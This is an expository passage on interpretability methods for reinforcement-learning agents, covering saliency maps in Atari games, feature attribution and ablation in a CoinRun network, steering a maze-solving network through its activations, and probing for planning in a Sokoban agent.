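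A third experiment is less conclusive. A simulated arm had to press one of four buttons, using both a camera image and information about its own joints. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied mostly on the joint information, as if they had memorised the movements, while agents trained with moving buttons relied more on the buttons in the image. The researchers suggest that the first group had overfitted to the joint information. But the second group also performed far worse, so the groups differed in more than the inputs they relied on. Testing the first group with moved buttons would be a more direct way to check for overfitting.

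This approach covers only objects that somebody has labelled in advance. It also can't easily represent a relation between objects, such as the distance from the paddle to the ball, which may be what the policy uses.

### When people turn maps into explanations

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers to see how researchers had been using saliency maps, and collected 46 claims from 11 of them. In all 46, the researchers treated bright areas as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Eight of the claims came from Greydanus and colleagues' readings of their Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout maps. Three of the 46 claims had more direct evidence, but none of these eight did.

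Some of the claims were hard to test. One was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. The claim includes no account of what the agent would have done if it had understood the diver correctly, so no observation could count against it.

#### Changing the game instead of the picture

To show where saliency methods intervene, Atrey and colleagues drew a causal graph of an agent playing a game. In simplified form, it looks like this:

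$$\text{game state} \to \text{pixels} \to \text{network outputs} \to \text{action} \to \text{next game state}$$

Blurring a patch changes the pixels but not the game state. Atrey and colleagues call this a *distortion*, and their own experiments change the game state instead.

Even then, the experimenter has to leave the concept of interest unchanged. Sliding the Breakout wall sideways is *semantics-preserving* because the tunnel moves but is still a tunnel. A change with unintended side effects is a *fat-hand* intervention. For example, moving the player's character also changes its distance from every enemy.

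They also recommend a standard form for claims based on saliency: these objects are bright on the map, so the agent has learned this representation, which leads to this behaviour. A claim with all three parts is specific enough to be proved wrong. They tested three such claims about agents trained with A2C, using Jacobian, blur and object-masking maps.

#### The Breakout tunnel

Atrey and colleagues first tested the claim that agents aim for a tunnel. When they slid the wall sideways, the tunnel became less bright as it moved left and brighter as it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the wall, but the original pattern didn't return. The brightness therefore depended on where things were on the screen, not only on whether there was a tunnel.

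This rules out the idea that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are, but it may still aim at a tunnel in the place where it usually digs one. To test that, the experimenters would have to record where the agent sends the ball as well as the map.

#### The Amidar score

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as bright as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues therefore tested the claim that the agent uses the score as a guide to its route, which could work because the game unfolds in the same way each time. They changed the displayed score in four ways:

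- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

All four changes affected the rewards the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score display changed over time almost as it did in normal play. With the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but their table shows only one insignificant correlation. Either way, the correlations are weak, and even the strongest accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

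So the map poorly predicted how much a given change would hurt performance. But it correctly showed that the score display mattered, which few people would have suspected without it.

#### The distance of enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues thought enemies looked brighter near the player, which would fit an agent that had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. They first measured the distance and brightness of five enemies over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved the enemies closer or farther away.

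In the object-masking maps, an enemy's brightness had no consistent relation to its distance in normal play, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on it, so the impression that closer enemies were brighter was mostly wrong. In the blur maps, closer enemies were somewhat brighter in normal play, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32. But this relation almost disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, so something other than distance probably caused it.

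These results count against an explanation of the maps. The experiment measured brightness, not whether the agent avoided nearby enemies, so it doesn't show that the agent fails to notice them.

### Checking the maps against the network

When a claim based on a map is wrong, the map may be inaccurate or the person may have misread it. Huber and colleagues raised this problem with the case studies and tried to test the maps without a human reader. They compared five methods that make maps by changing the image, including the blur method and SARFA, on DQN agents for four Atari games.

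The first check replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot when its weights are replaced. The blur maps changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer turns the network's internal activity into action values.

Huber and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the method at a time. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made little difference. Measuring only the change in the chosen action's value, instead of adding up the changes for all the actions, made the maps depend much more on the learned weights. This is probably because a patch that strongly affects the last hidden layer will usually cause a large total change in the outputs, even if the output weights are random. The original map may therefore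 mostly show which patches affect that layer, and show little about which ones favour the chosen action.

The second check began with a completely covered image and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the total, starting with those the map rated most important. If the map is accurate, the network's output for the chosen action should recover quickly. Huber and colleagues measured this output in two ways. One was the action's value. The other was its advantage over the average action:

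$$A(I,a) = q(I,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} q(I,a')$$

Here $q(I,a)$ is the value of action $a$ for image $I$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. In the three-action example, erasing the bonus light lowers the value of "up" from 2 to 1 but leaves its advantage at 1.

No method was best at everything. When black covered the hidden pixels, a method that blocks out square patches did very well on value and SARFA did best on advantage, except in Breakout, where a method that covers groups of similar pixels did best on most measures. When random noise covered the hidden pixels, both the patch method and SARFA did badly. Randomly generated maps even beat all five methods on advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

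The patch method and SARFA had both used black patches to make their maps. When Huber and colleagues switched the patch method to grey patches and SARFA to blurring, the results improved greatly in the test that used noise but fell to about the level of random maps in the test that used black. How a method hides pixels can therefore matter as much as the formula it uses to score them, and a single test can make almost any method look good or bad.

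### What a bright patch is evidence for

A map made by changing the image records the results of many small experiments. If the blur method highlights the ball, then blurring the ball on that screen changed the network's output. This doesn't establish that the network treats the patch as a ball, that it uses the ball's position rather than its colour, or that the agent would behave differently over the next few seconds if the ball were elsewhere.

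A dark patch on the map is even weaker evidence, and it is risky to conclude from the map alone that the agent ignores the object there. Another object may supply the same information, the agent may remember that information from earlier screens, or the blur may have left enough of the object visible.

Atrey and colleagues see saliency maps as a tool for exploration, which can suggest what to test but can't replace the test. Three claims in their survey had more direct evidence, and two of them show how this can work. Annasamy and Sycara's maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they put an extra pellet right beside a route it had taken in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and made its usual moves. A Space Invaders agent seemed to have a fixed habit of shooting from the left, which worked well against the usual triangular formation of ships. When they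 turned the formation upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it.

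## Finding what a game-playing network detects

A saliency map shows where on the screen a change affects an agent's output, but not what the network has recognised there. To find that out, researchers have to examine the layers between the image and the output. In 2020, a group of researchers did this in unusual detail for an agent that plays CoinRun, a game where the player has to get past hazards to reach a coin at the end of the level. They found channels that respond to particular objects, used them to explain the agent's mistakes, and checked some of their conclusions by editing the network.

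The network was trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps on the original version of CoinRun, which differs slightly from the Procgen version. It receives one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time and has no memory. Two small squares in the top left corner show the player's horizontal and vertical speed as shades of grey, so a single image shows how the player is moving. The only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin. The value function therefore estimates the probability that the agent will finish the level, with a small discount for the time it takes.

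The researchers also designed the network to be easy to study. It has five convolutional layers, far fewer than the Impala encoder they started from. Having fewer layers concentrated the object-detecting channels in the third layer, rather than spreading them across several layers, mixed with channels that were harder to interpret. An agent whose network wasn't designed this way may be harder to study.

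### Dividing the value estimate among hidden units

Attribution divides a network's output among its inputs or internal units. To apply it to the third layer, we can split the value function in two:

$$V(x) = F(A(x))$$

$A(x)$ is the layer's activity for image $x$, and $F$ is the part of the network that computes the value estimate from that activity. One simple way to assign each unit credit for the estimate is to multiply its activity by the gradient of $F$ with respect to that activity. But a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change from the current activity. Suppose the value estimate rises by 1 as a unit's activity goes from 0 to 1, then stays the same at higher activity. If the unit's activity is 2, the gradient is 0 and the unit gets no credit, although the estimate would be 1 lower if its activity were 0.

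The researchers used *integrated gradients*, which scales the whole layer's activity up from zero to its actual level and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the unit's activity of 2 gives the unit a credit of 1.

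The credits of all the units add up to the change in the value estimate. Write $a$ for the layer's activity and $a_i$ for that of unit $i$. As $\alpha$ increases, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\alpha a) = \sum_i a_i\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $F(a) - F(0)$, the estimate for this screen minus the estimate when the whole layer is inactive. Integrating each term on the right gives one unit's attribution. The researchers approximated the integral using ten points. They call positive attributions "good news" and negative ones "bad news".

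Attributions add up to the correct total, but they don't always predict the effect of silencing a unit. For example, if the output is the product of two units' activities and both activities are 1, each unit gets a credit of 0.5, but silencing either one lowers the output by 1.

### Grouping channels into features

Integrated gradients gives a number for every channel at every position, which is too much to read. The researchers condensed these numbers with *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF). They took a few thousand screens from the agent's play and made a table $X$ of attributions, with a row for each position on each screen and a column for each of the layer's 32 channels. NMF approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones:

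$$X \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\quad H \ge 0$$

Each row of $H$ is a feature, a set of weights for the 32 channels. $W$ records how much of each feature is present at each position. Because no entry can be negative, features cannot cancel each other out. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows.

They worked out what each feature detects by looking at the patches of screen where it was strongest. When they asked for four features, they got one for buzzsaws, one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for the player or an enemy moving right. Applying NMF to the layer's raw activity also gave recognisable features, but these were often less important, because a channel can respond strongly to something that has little effect on the value estimate.

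The feature names are approximate. The coin feature also responded to the horizontal speed square when it was white, which means the player was moving right at full speed. One channel can detect both because the speed squares never move and coins never appear in that corner. Another feature, "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", often responded to platforms without buzzsaws, even though all its example patches contained a buzzsaw. The examples were chosen for the strongest responses, which can hide what a feature usually responds to.

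Most features consisted almost entirely of one channel, so NMF mainly picked out the important channels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a similar result for a box-pushing puzzle game. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a layer's activity using a few features at a time. Every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel. For features related to actions, the channels scored an average of 5.9 percentage points higher than the autoencoder features on F1, a measure of accuracy. Single channels may not represent features so well in larger networks.

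### What the features explained

The CoinRun agent failed on about 1 level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one case, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the player was in the air. The player drifted too far to the right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late to avoid. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, but because the player was standing on a box, this made it step off and land on an enemy. In a third, the platform below the player moved out of view during a jump, and the player didn't go far enough to land on it.

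The lack of memory accounts for the first and third failures, because the network can't use what it saw a moment ago. Bad luck often contributed too, because the agent draws its actions at random from the network's probabilities. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them by changing the game, and they chose the examples by hand. A good test for the hidden buzzsaw would be to replay the jump without the enemy in the way and see whether the agent avoids the buzzsaw.

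They also looked for steps where things turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted. At one step, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall. At another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw feature responded to the player's grey-blue character crouching against a mottled background. Each error lasted one step and didn't affect what the agent did.

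There is reason to doubt the second explanation. On that screen, most features had large positive and negative attributions at once, and a significant part of the attribution didn't belong to any feature. The researchers had no good explanation for this, but they suggested that features may interact in more complicated ways when the network's output is extreme.

### Removing a feature from the weights

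If the buzzsaw feature really is how the agent detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into them and leave its other abilities alone. The researchers tested this by editing the weights of the next layer. Write $v$ for the feature's weights on the 32 channels, arranged as a column. The matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\mathsf{T}}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes the part of the layer's activity that points in the direction of $v$. It turns $v$ itself into zero and leaves anything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. The researchers built $P$ into the next layer's weights, so that layer no longer received the feature. Because $v$ was nearly a single channel, this was almost the same as cutting all the connections from that channel. It is a permanent change, unlike editing the activity while the network runs.

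They tested each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures.

| Network and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

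Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and did no measurable harm elsewhere. This experiment is much better evidence than the stories about individual failures, because it tests a specific prediction about behaviour. It also shows that the policy uses the feature, although the researchers found it by studying the value function.

Removing the feature for left-moving enemies had a slightly less precise effect, since failures due to right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can change direction, so some that the agent failed to detect while they were moving left may have turned around before they hit the player.

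Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.83 percentage points, while removing the feature raised it by 12.39, so this first edit made the agent only about 39% blind to buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers hadn't found.

### Why artificial images showed nothing

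Another way to find out what a channel detects is to generate an image that activates it. Gradient ascent starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to make the channel more active. With image classifiers, this can produce recognisable textures and parts of objects. For the CoinRun network, it produced featureless clouds of colour in every layer after the first.

The researchers tried many remedies, but none helped noticeably. They shifted the image slightly between steps, penalised extreme colours, and aimed at NMF features instead of single channels. They also retrained the network with randomly generated artwork for the objects, and with noise added to the images.

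*Understanding RL Vision* proposes that gradient ascent fails to produce interpretable images because CoinRun requires very little visual ability. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, so a network can recognise a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of coloured pixels without learning its shape. This works on real screens, but gradient ascent soon produces images that the game can't draw, and the network responds to them unpredictably. The attributions are also very concentrated, which fits this explanation. In one example, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the total.

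### Does varied training make a network easier to read?

The researchers could easily find interpretable features only in the third layer, which detects objects. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorised colour patterns, and later ones contained mixtures of objects that were hard to interpret. The arrangement of objects is also what varies between CoinRun's levels, while the artwork and rules stay almost the same.

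This led the researchers to propose the *diversity hypothesis*, which holds that people can usually make sense of a network's features at some level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if the training data vary enough at that level, and not otherwise. A network trained on only a few game levels can memorise them, and what it memorises need not be anything a person would recognise. When there are many game levels, it does better to learn features that work in all of them, such as a coin detector. The researchers don't expect variety always to be enough, because a feature also has to be useful for the task.

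To test this, they trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then independently judged eight features from each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table shows averages of the published results.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
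| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.8% to 52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6.3% to 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10.0% to 21.3% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 23.8% to 45.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.8% to 90.0% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75.0% to 90.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70.0% to 96.3% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the training score didn't show which networks had merely memorised the levels. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left. Its features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects.

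The overall trend is clear, but the ratings are a weak measurement. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%. The researchers say the ratings weren't fully blind, because they could tell from a smooth value graph that a network had memorised its levels. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which introduces selection bias. They call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

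The definition of "interpretable" is also a problem. A feature scored well if it consistently focused on the same objects and its effect on the value estimate made sense, and background objects were not supposed to matter. But "this network identifies the level from its background and uses that to estimate how far away the end is" would be an understandable explanation. Because the ratings marked such features down, they partly measured whether the network had learned the right thing, so some of the link between interpretability and success on new levels came from the definition itself.

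The experiment also can't separate the effects of variety and generalisation, because both increased with the number of levels. Global average pooling could help separate them, since it improves results on new Procgen levels without adding training levels. If pooled networks also had more interpretable features, that would suggest generalisation matters more than variety.

The failure of the artificial images complicates the hypothesis. Features in the middle of the network were hard to visualise, apparently because the low-level patterns that earlier layers detect had too little variety. Adding visual variety didn't help, perhaps because the agent could still win the game with the same simple tricks. The researchers suggest that variety may need to be judged by what the task requires.

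#### Later evidence

No study up to 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment with different numbers of levels and measured interpretability. The link between variety and generalisation has more support. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) finds that about 1,000 levels are enough to close the gap between training and test performance in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid games. That is far fewer than Procgen needs, so how much variety an agent needs depends on the game.

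The most relevant results on interpretability don't fit the hypothesis very well. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which predates the hypothesis, compared agents trained with and without random changes to the appearance of a simulated environment. The changes made the agents' internal representations more robust but also more entangled, meaning the different kinds of information in them were harder to separate. Variety may therefore produce features that generalise without making them easy to interpret.

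Outside reinforcement learning, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how easily people could interpret nine vision models. Models with larger training sets were no easier to interpret, and the newest models seemed harder to interpret than older designs. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of varied training data, because a larger set of photographs isn't necessarily more varied in the relevant way, and even the smallest set may have been varied enough.

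### When attributions have the wrong sign

Attributions in the 2020 study were usually positive for coins and negative for enemies, as one would expect, but sometimes the sign was wrong. On one screen, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. Langosco and colleagues had the same problem when they mapped how each pixel affected the value estimate in their CoinRun network. Because buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate, the researchers ignored the signs and looked only at the size of each effect.

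The researchers' best guess in 2020 was that this happens because some things nearly always appear together. In CoinRun, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Training can't distinguish between these because the total is the same.

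The difference matters once someone moves the coin. A coin in the middle of the level would raise the first network's estimate by 1 point and the second's by 3. A third network could assign both points to the wall, so a coin in the middle would not change its estimate. A strange sign may therefore correctly describe an arbitrary result of training. It can also help predict how the network will respond when the coin and wall are separated.

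### Good news that the agent runs past

The researchers who ran the moved-coin experiment also tested the 2020 network in their modified game. Unless the agent happened to bump into the coin, it ran past it to the end of the level, as their own agents did. So even if coins raise the value function's estimate, that doesn't make the agent go to them wherever they are.

A network's value function could assign a high value to coins even though its policy is to go right, partly because the value function doesn't choose the actions. PPO uses it during training to estimate how well each action turned out, but when the agent plays, only the action probabilities matter.

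That may not be the whole explanation, because the value function might not respond to moved coins either. In the network that Langosco and colleagues trained, a visible coin made no discernible difference to the value estimate. When the researchers who moved the coin used the 2020 tools on the modified game, coins generally no longer had a positive attribution. No feature seemed to detect coins in every setting, and several responded to other things as well as coins, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground.

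One of the 2020 researchers agreed that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but pointed out problems with this use of the tools:

- The 2020 network had learned the original CoinRun, but the modified game was based on the Procgen version, which has no speed squares. The screens were therefore unfamiliar in more ways than the position of the coin.
- The analysis used the modified game both to choose the features and to calculate the attributions. The coin feature might still have had some effect on the value estimate, but too little for NMF to select it. Choosing the features in the original game and then measuring them in the modified one would show this.
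- If the attribution really did fall, there are two possible reasons. The coin channel may respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers may give its response less weight. The researcher thought it was probably a mixture of both.

Recording the channel's activity would be an easy way to check the last point. The background shape that the network mistook for a coin was next to a wall, where coins normally are, which is a small hint that context matters.

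Another experiment tested whether the coin could be detected much later in the network. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* describes a CoinRun agent that can hand control to an expert. The researchers trained two programs to decide when it should do so, one using the screen image and the other using the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer. The first handed over control on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The second did so on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges, where the coin often was.

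The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. That conclusion is too strong, because ledges may have been easier for the second helper to use even though some information about the coin was available. Training a probe to predict whether a coin is on the screen would be a more direct test. The result is also compatible with the coin feature from 2020, because a channel in the third layer could detect coins and later layers could discard that information, which an agent that always goes right doesn't need.

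#### Changing one thing at a time

Coins and walls appear together in ordinary play, so the clearest way to find out what a value function has learned is to separate them. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used this approach in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They studied Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. Their PPO agent received symbols describing the scene instead of pixels, so they could add or remove a single object without changing anything else.

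Naderi and colleagues compared four versions of each scene, with the diamond and the pickaxe each either present or absent. In 95.61% of cases the value estimate was highest when both were present. This doesn't prove that the network had learned that the pickaxe is needed to get the diamond, because an estimate that just added credit for each object would also be highest with both. But having more items usually lowered this agent's estimate, apparently because a full inventory means that the player has already collected most of the rewards. When the researchers gave the agent an inventory from late in the game, the estimate fell in both early and late scenes in 89.1% of the pairs they tested. The pickaxe therefore probably raised the estimate because it made the diamond obtainable.

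Naderi and colleagues used a stricter test for water. They measured how much nearby water raised the value estimate and checked whether the increase was largest when the player was both thirsty and in poor health, which it was in 82.25% of cases. They conclude that the value function contains a model of the world. Their results show that it has learned when certain objects are valuable, but not that it can predict what will happen next.

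Even with an accurate value function, we can't tell how the agent will behave. The Crafter agent collected a diamond in only 35.0% of its games, and 69.0% of them ended when it walked into lava. The agent lost reward for gradually losing health but not for dying in lava. When the researchers added a penalty for dying, it stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often.

*200 COP in MI*, a list of research questions about how neural networks work internally, includes the open problem of using tools like these to predict that a CoinRun agent will run past a moved coin. To be convincing, the prediction would have to be based on examining the network and made before anyone watched it play the modified game. It would also have to concern the action probabilities, for example by showing that removing the coin feature barely changes them, while removing whatever detects the route to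 the right changes them noticeably.

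## Locating goals and plans inside the network

Researchers can test whether a channel detects coins or buzzsaws by comparing its activity with what is on the screen. An agent's destination or plan is harder to check because it exists only inside the network, if at all. Researchers have looked for both, most thoroughly in a network that solves mazes and in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban. They find where the network holds the information, work out how the network uses it, and then change it to see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

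### Reading a network's activity and changing it

To find information, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as its input. The network itself stays frozen. A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score, which is a weighted sum of the activity $g$, and picks the answer with the highest score:

$$l_k = w_k^{\mathsf{T}} g$$

If the probe is accurate on new games, the network's activity contains the information in a form that is easy to extract. But the network may not use that information, as *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) points out. For example, a probe might read the score from a Pong network's activity because the score is on the screen, even if the score never affects the action.

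*Activation resampling*, also called activation patching, tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on two situations, copy part of its activity from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. In *activation editing*, they replace part of the activity with values they choose. Both methods leave the weights unchanged, unlike the edit that made the CoinRun agent partly blind to buzzsaws.

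### Eleven channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. The network has 3.5 million parameters, and in its training levels the cheese was somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right.

Most mazes have a *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split. Across 5,239 such mazes, with the cheese placed outside the region where it appeared in training, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so it does not simply ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

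A statistical model predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so the model made over a third fewer errors. Most of the improvement came from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the other two lowered it by less than one percentage point.

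Mini and colleagues also conclude that the agent is drawn to cheese that looks close, even when the walking route is long. The evidence for this is weaker, because in several of the other networks they checked, the straight-line distance from the decision square had no effect once the statistical model included the other two distances.

#### Copying activity from another maze

About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. If these channels carry only that position, copying in their activity from another maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behavior, even if all the walls are different. Copying in activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were in that other position.

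In 200 mazes, copying the channels' activations from a maze with the cheese in a different position changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same position. The channels therefore affect the choice largely through the position of the cheese, but they must also carry other information.

A broader test suggests that this other information matters more than the first result implies. It averaged the change in the action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

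| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But about 70% of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place. The test may understate the role of the cheese, since the best move at many squares doesn't depend on where the cheese is.

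#### Redirecting the agent with one number

Next, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. This is a large effect from changing one of 32,768 numbers, although they had tuned the size of the edit by hand on one maze.

To measure their control over the agent, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated

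$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}$ are the moves on the shortest path to the target and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of each move. $P$ is a kind of average probability of making the right move at each step. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.695 per step, the chance of ten right moves in a row is only about 3%, though an agent that makes a wrong move can still turn back. Squares far from the route to the corner were the hardest to target.

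Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. The network must therefore have other ways of responding to cheese that Mini and colleagues did not find, just as the CoinRun network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

#### Goal or perception?

Mini and colleagues say the 11 channels represent a goal. The results could also mean that the channels only encode where the cheese is, and that later layers determine whether the agent goes there.

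Another of their experiments supports this description. They recorded the network's activity at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector during play made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect, although it should have strengthened the agent's attraction to cheese if the vector represented the strength of that attraction. Subtracting the vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

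A further test would be to record the channels' activations in mazes where the agent goes to the corner instead of to the cheese. If the channels mark the cheese just as strongly in those mazes, they don't represent the agent's current destination.

The agent's tendency to go to the top-right corner made this network a case of goal misgeneralization, but the researchers didn't find channels for that corner. They built a "top-right vector" from two versions of a maze, one of which had an open path further into the corner. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go there.

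### What would count as planning

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Some agents handle this by trying out moves in a built-in or learned simulator and choosing the move that leads to the best result. A *model-free* agent has no such simulator, and it isn't trained to predict the next state of the game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such an agent had nonetheless learned to plan.

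An agent plans, by their definition, if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. An agent that relied on a large collection of good habits would not qualify, however well it played, nor would one whose network predicted its later moves but chose its next move without using those predictions.

Their agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory, stored as a set of grids and updated with small filters. The agent has three of these layers, each with 32 channels, and each channel is an 8 by 8 grid of numbers, so every square of the board has 32 numbers in each layer. The stack runs three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer on the next tick, and the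 memory carries over to the next move.

This agent's input is a code for each square rather than pixels. The code specifies which of seven things is there, such as a wall or a box on a target. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

### A map of future pushes

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might store its plan as a map. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible labels are up, down, left, right and never. The correct label depends on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could label the data only after each game ended.

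Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square, yet it did far better than a similar probe that received the square's contents instead. Adding the numbers for the surrounding squares hardly improved the probe. The network therefore seems to store information about each square at the matching place in its grids.

Outperforming probes that use the raw board is rather easy, because the contents of one square aren't enough to work out a route. But the same approach can also give a negative result. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list, with one entry for the next move, one for the move after that, and so on. Probes for those entries received a whole layer's activity and had 64 times as many weights, but they did only slightly better than probes that used the raw board. This is evidence against such a list, at least one that a linear probe could read.

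#### Watching the plan form

When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Over several ticks, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met. This resembles *bidirectional search*, a standard planning method that reduces computation by searching from both ends. The agent also seemed to extend several routes at once.

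Some routes changed in ways that suggest the agent was evaluating them. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way, and then switched to a longer route that worked. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows went around it. When they removed a wall and opened a shortcut, the arrows sometimes kept to the old route. These are selected examples, so they show that revision happens but not how often.

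#### The benefit of waiting

If the agent searches, extra computation before its first move should help. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation per game. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate during this time.

A more specific test used levels with a corridor. One box and its target were at the far end, and another box was beside its target at the entrance. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. A search that works backwards from the far end should take longer to discover this in a longer corridor. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14. A fixed habit such as "never block an entrance" wouldn't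 explain why longer corridors required more waiting.

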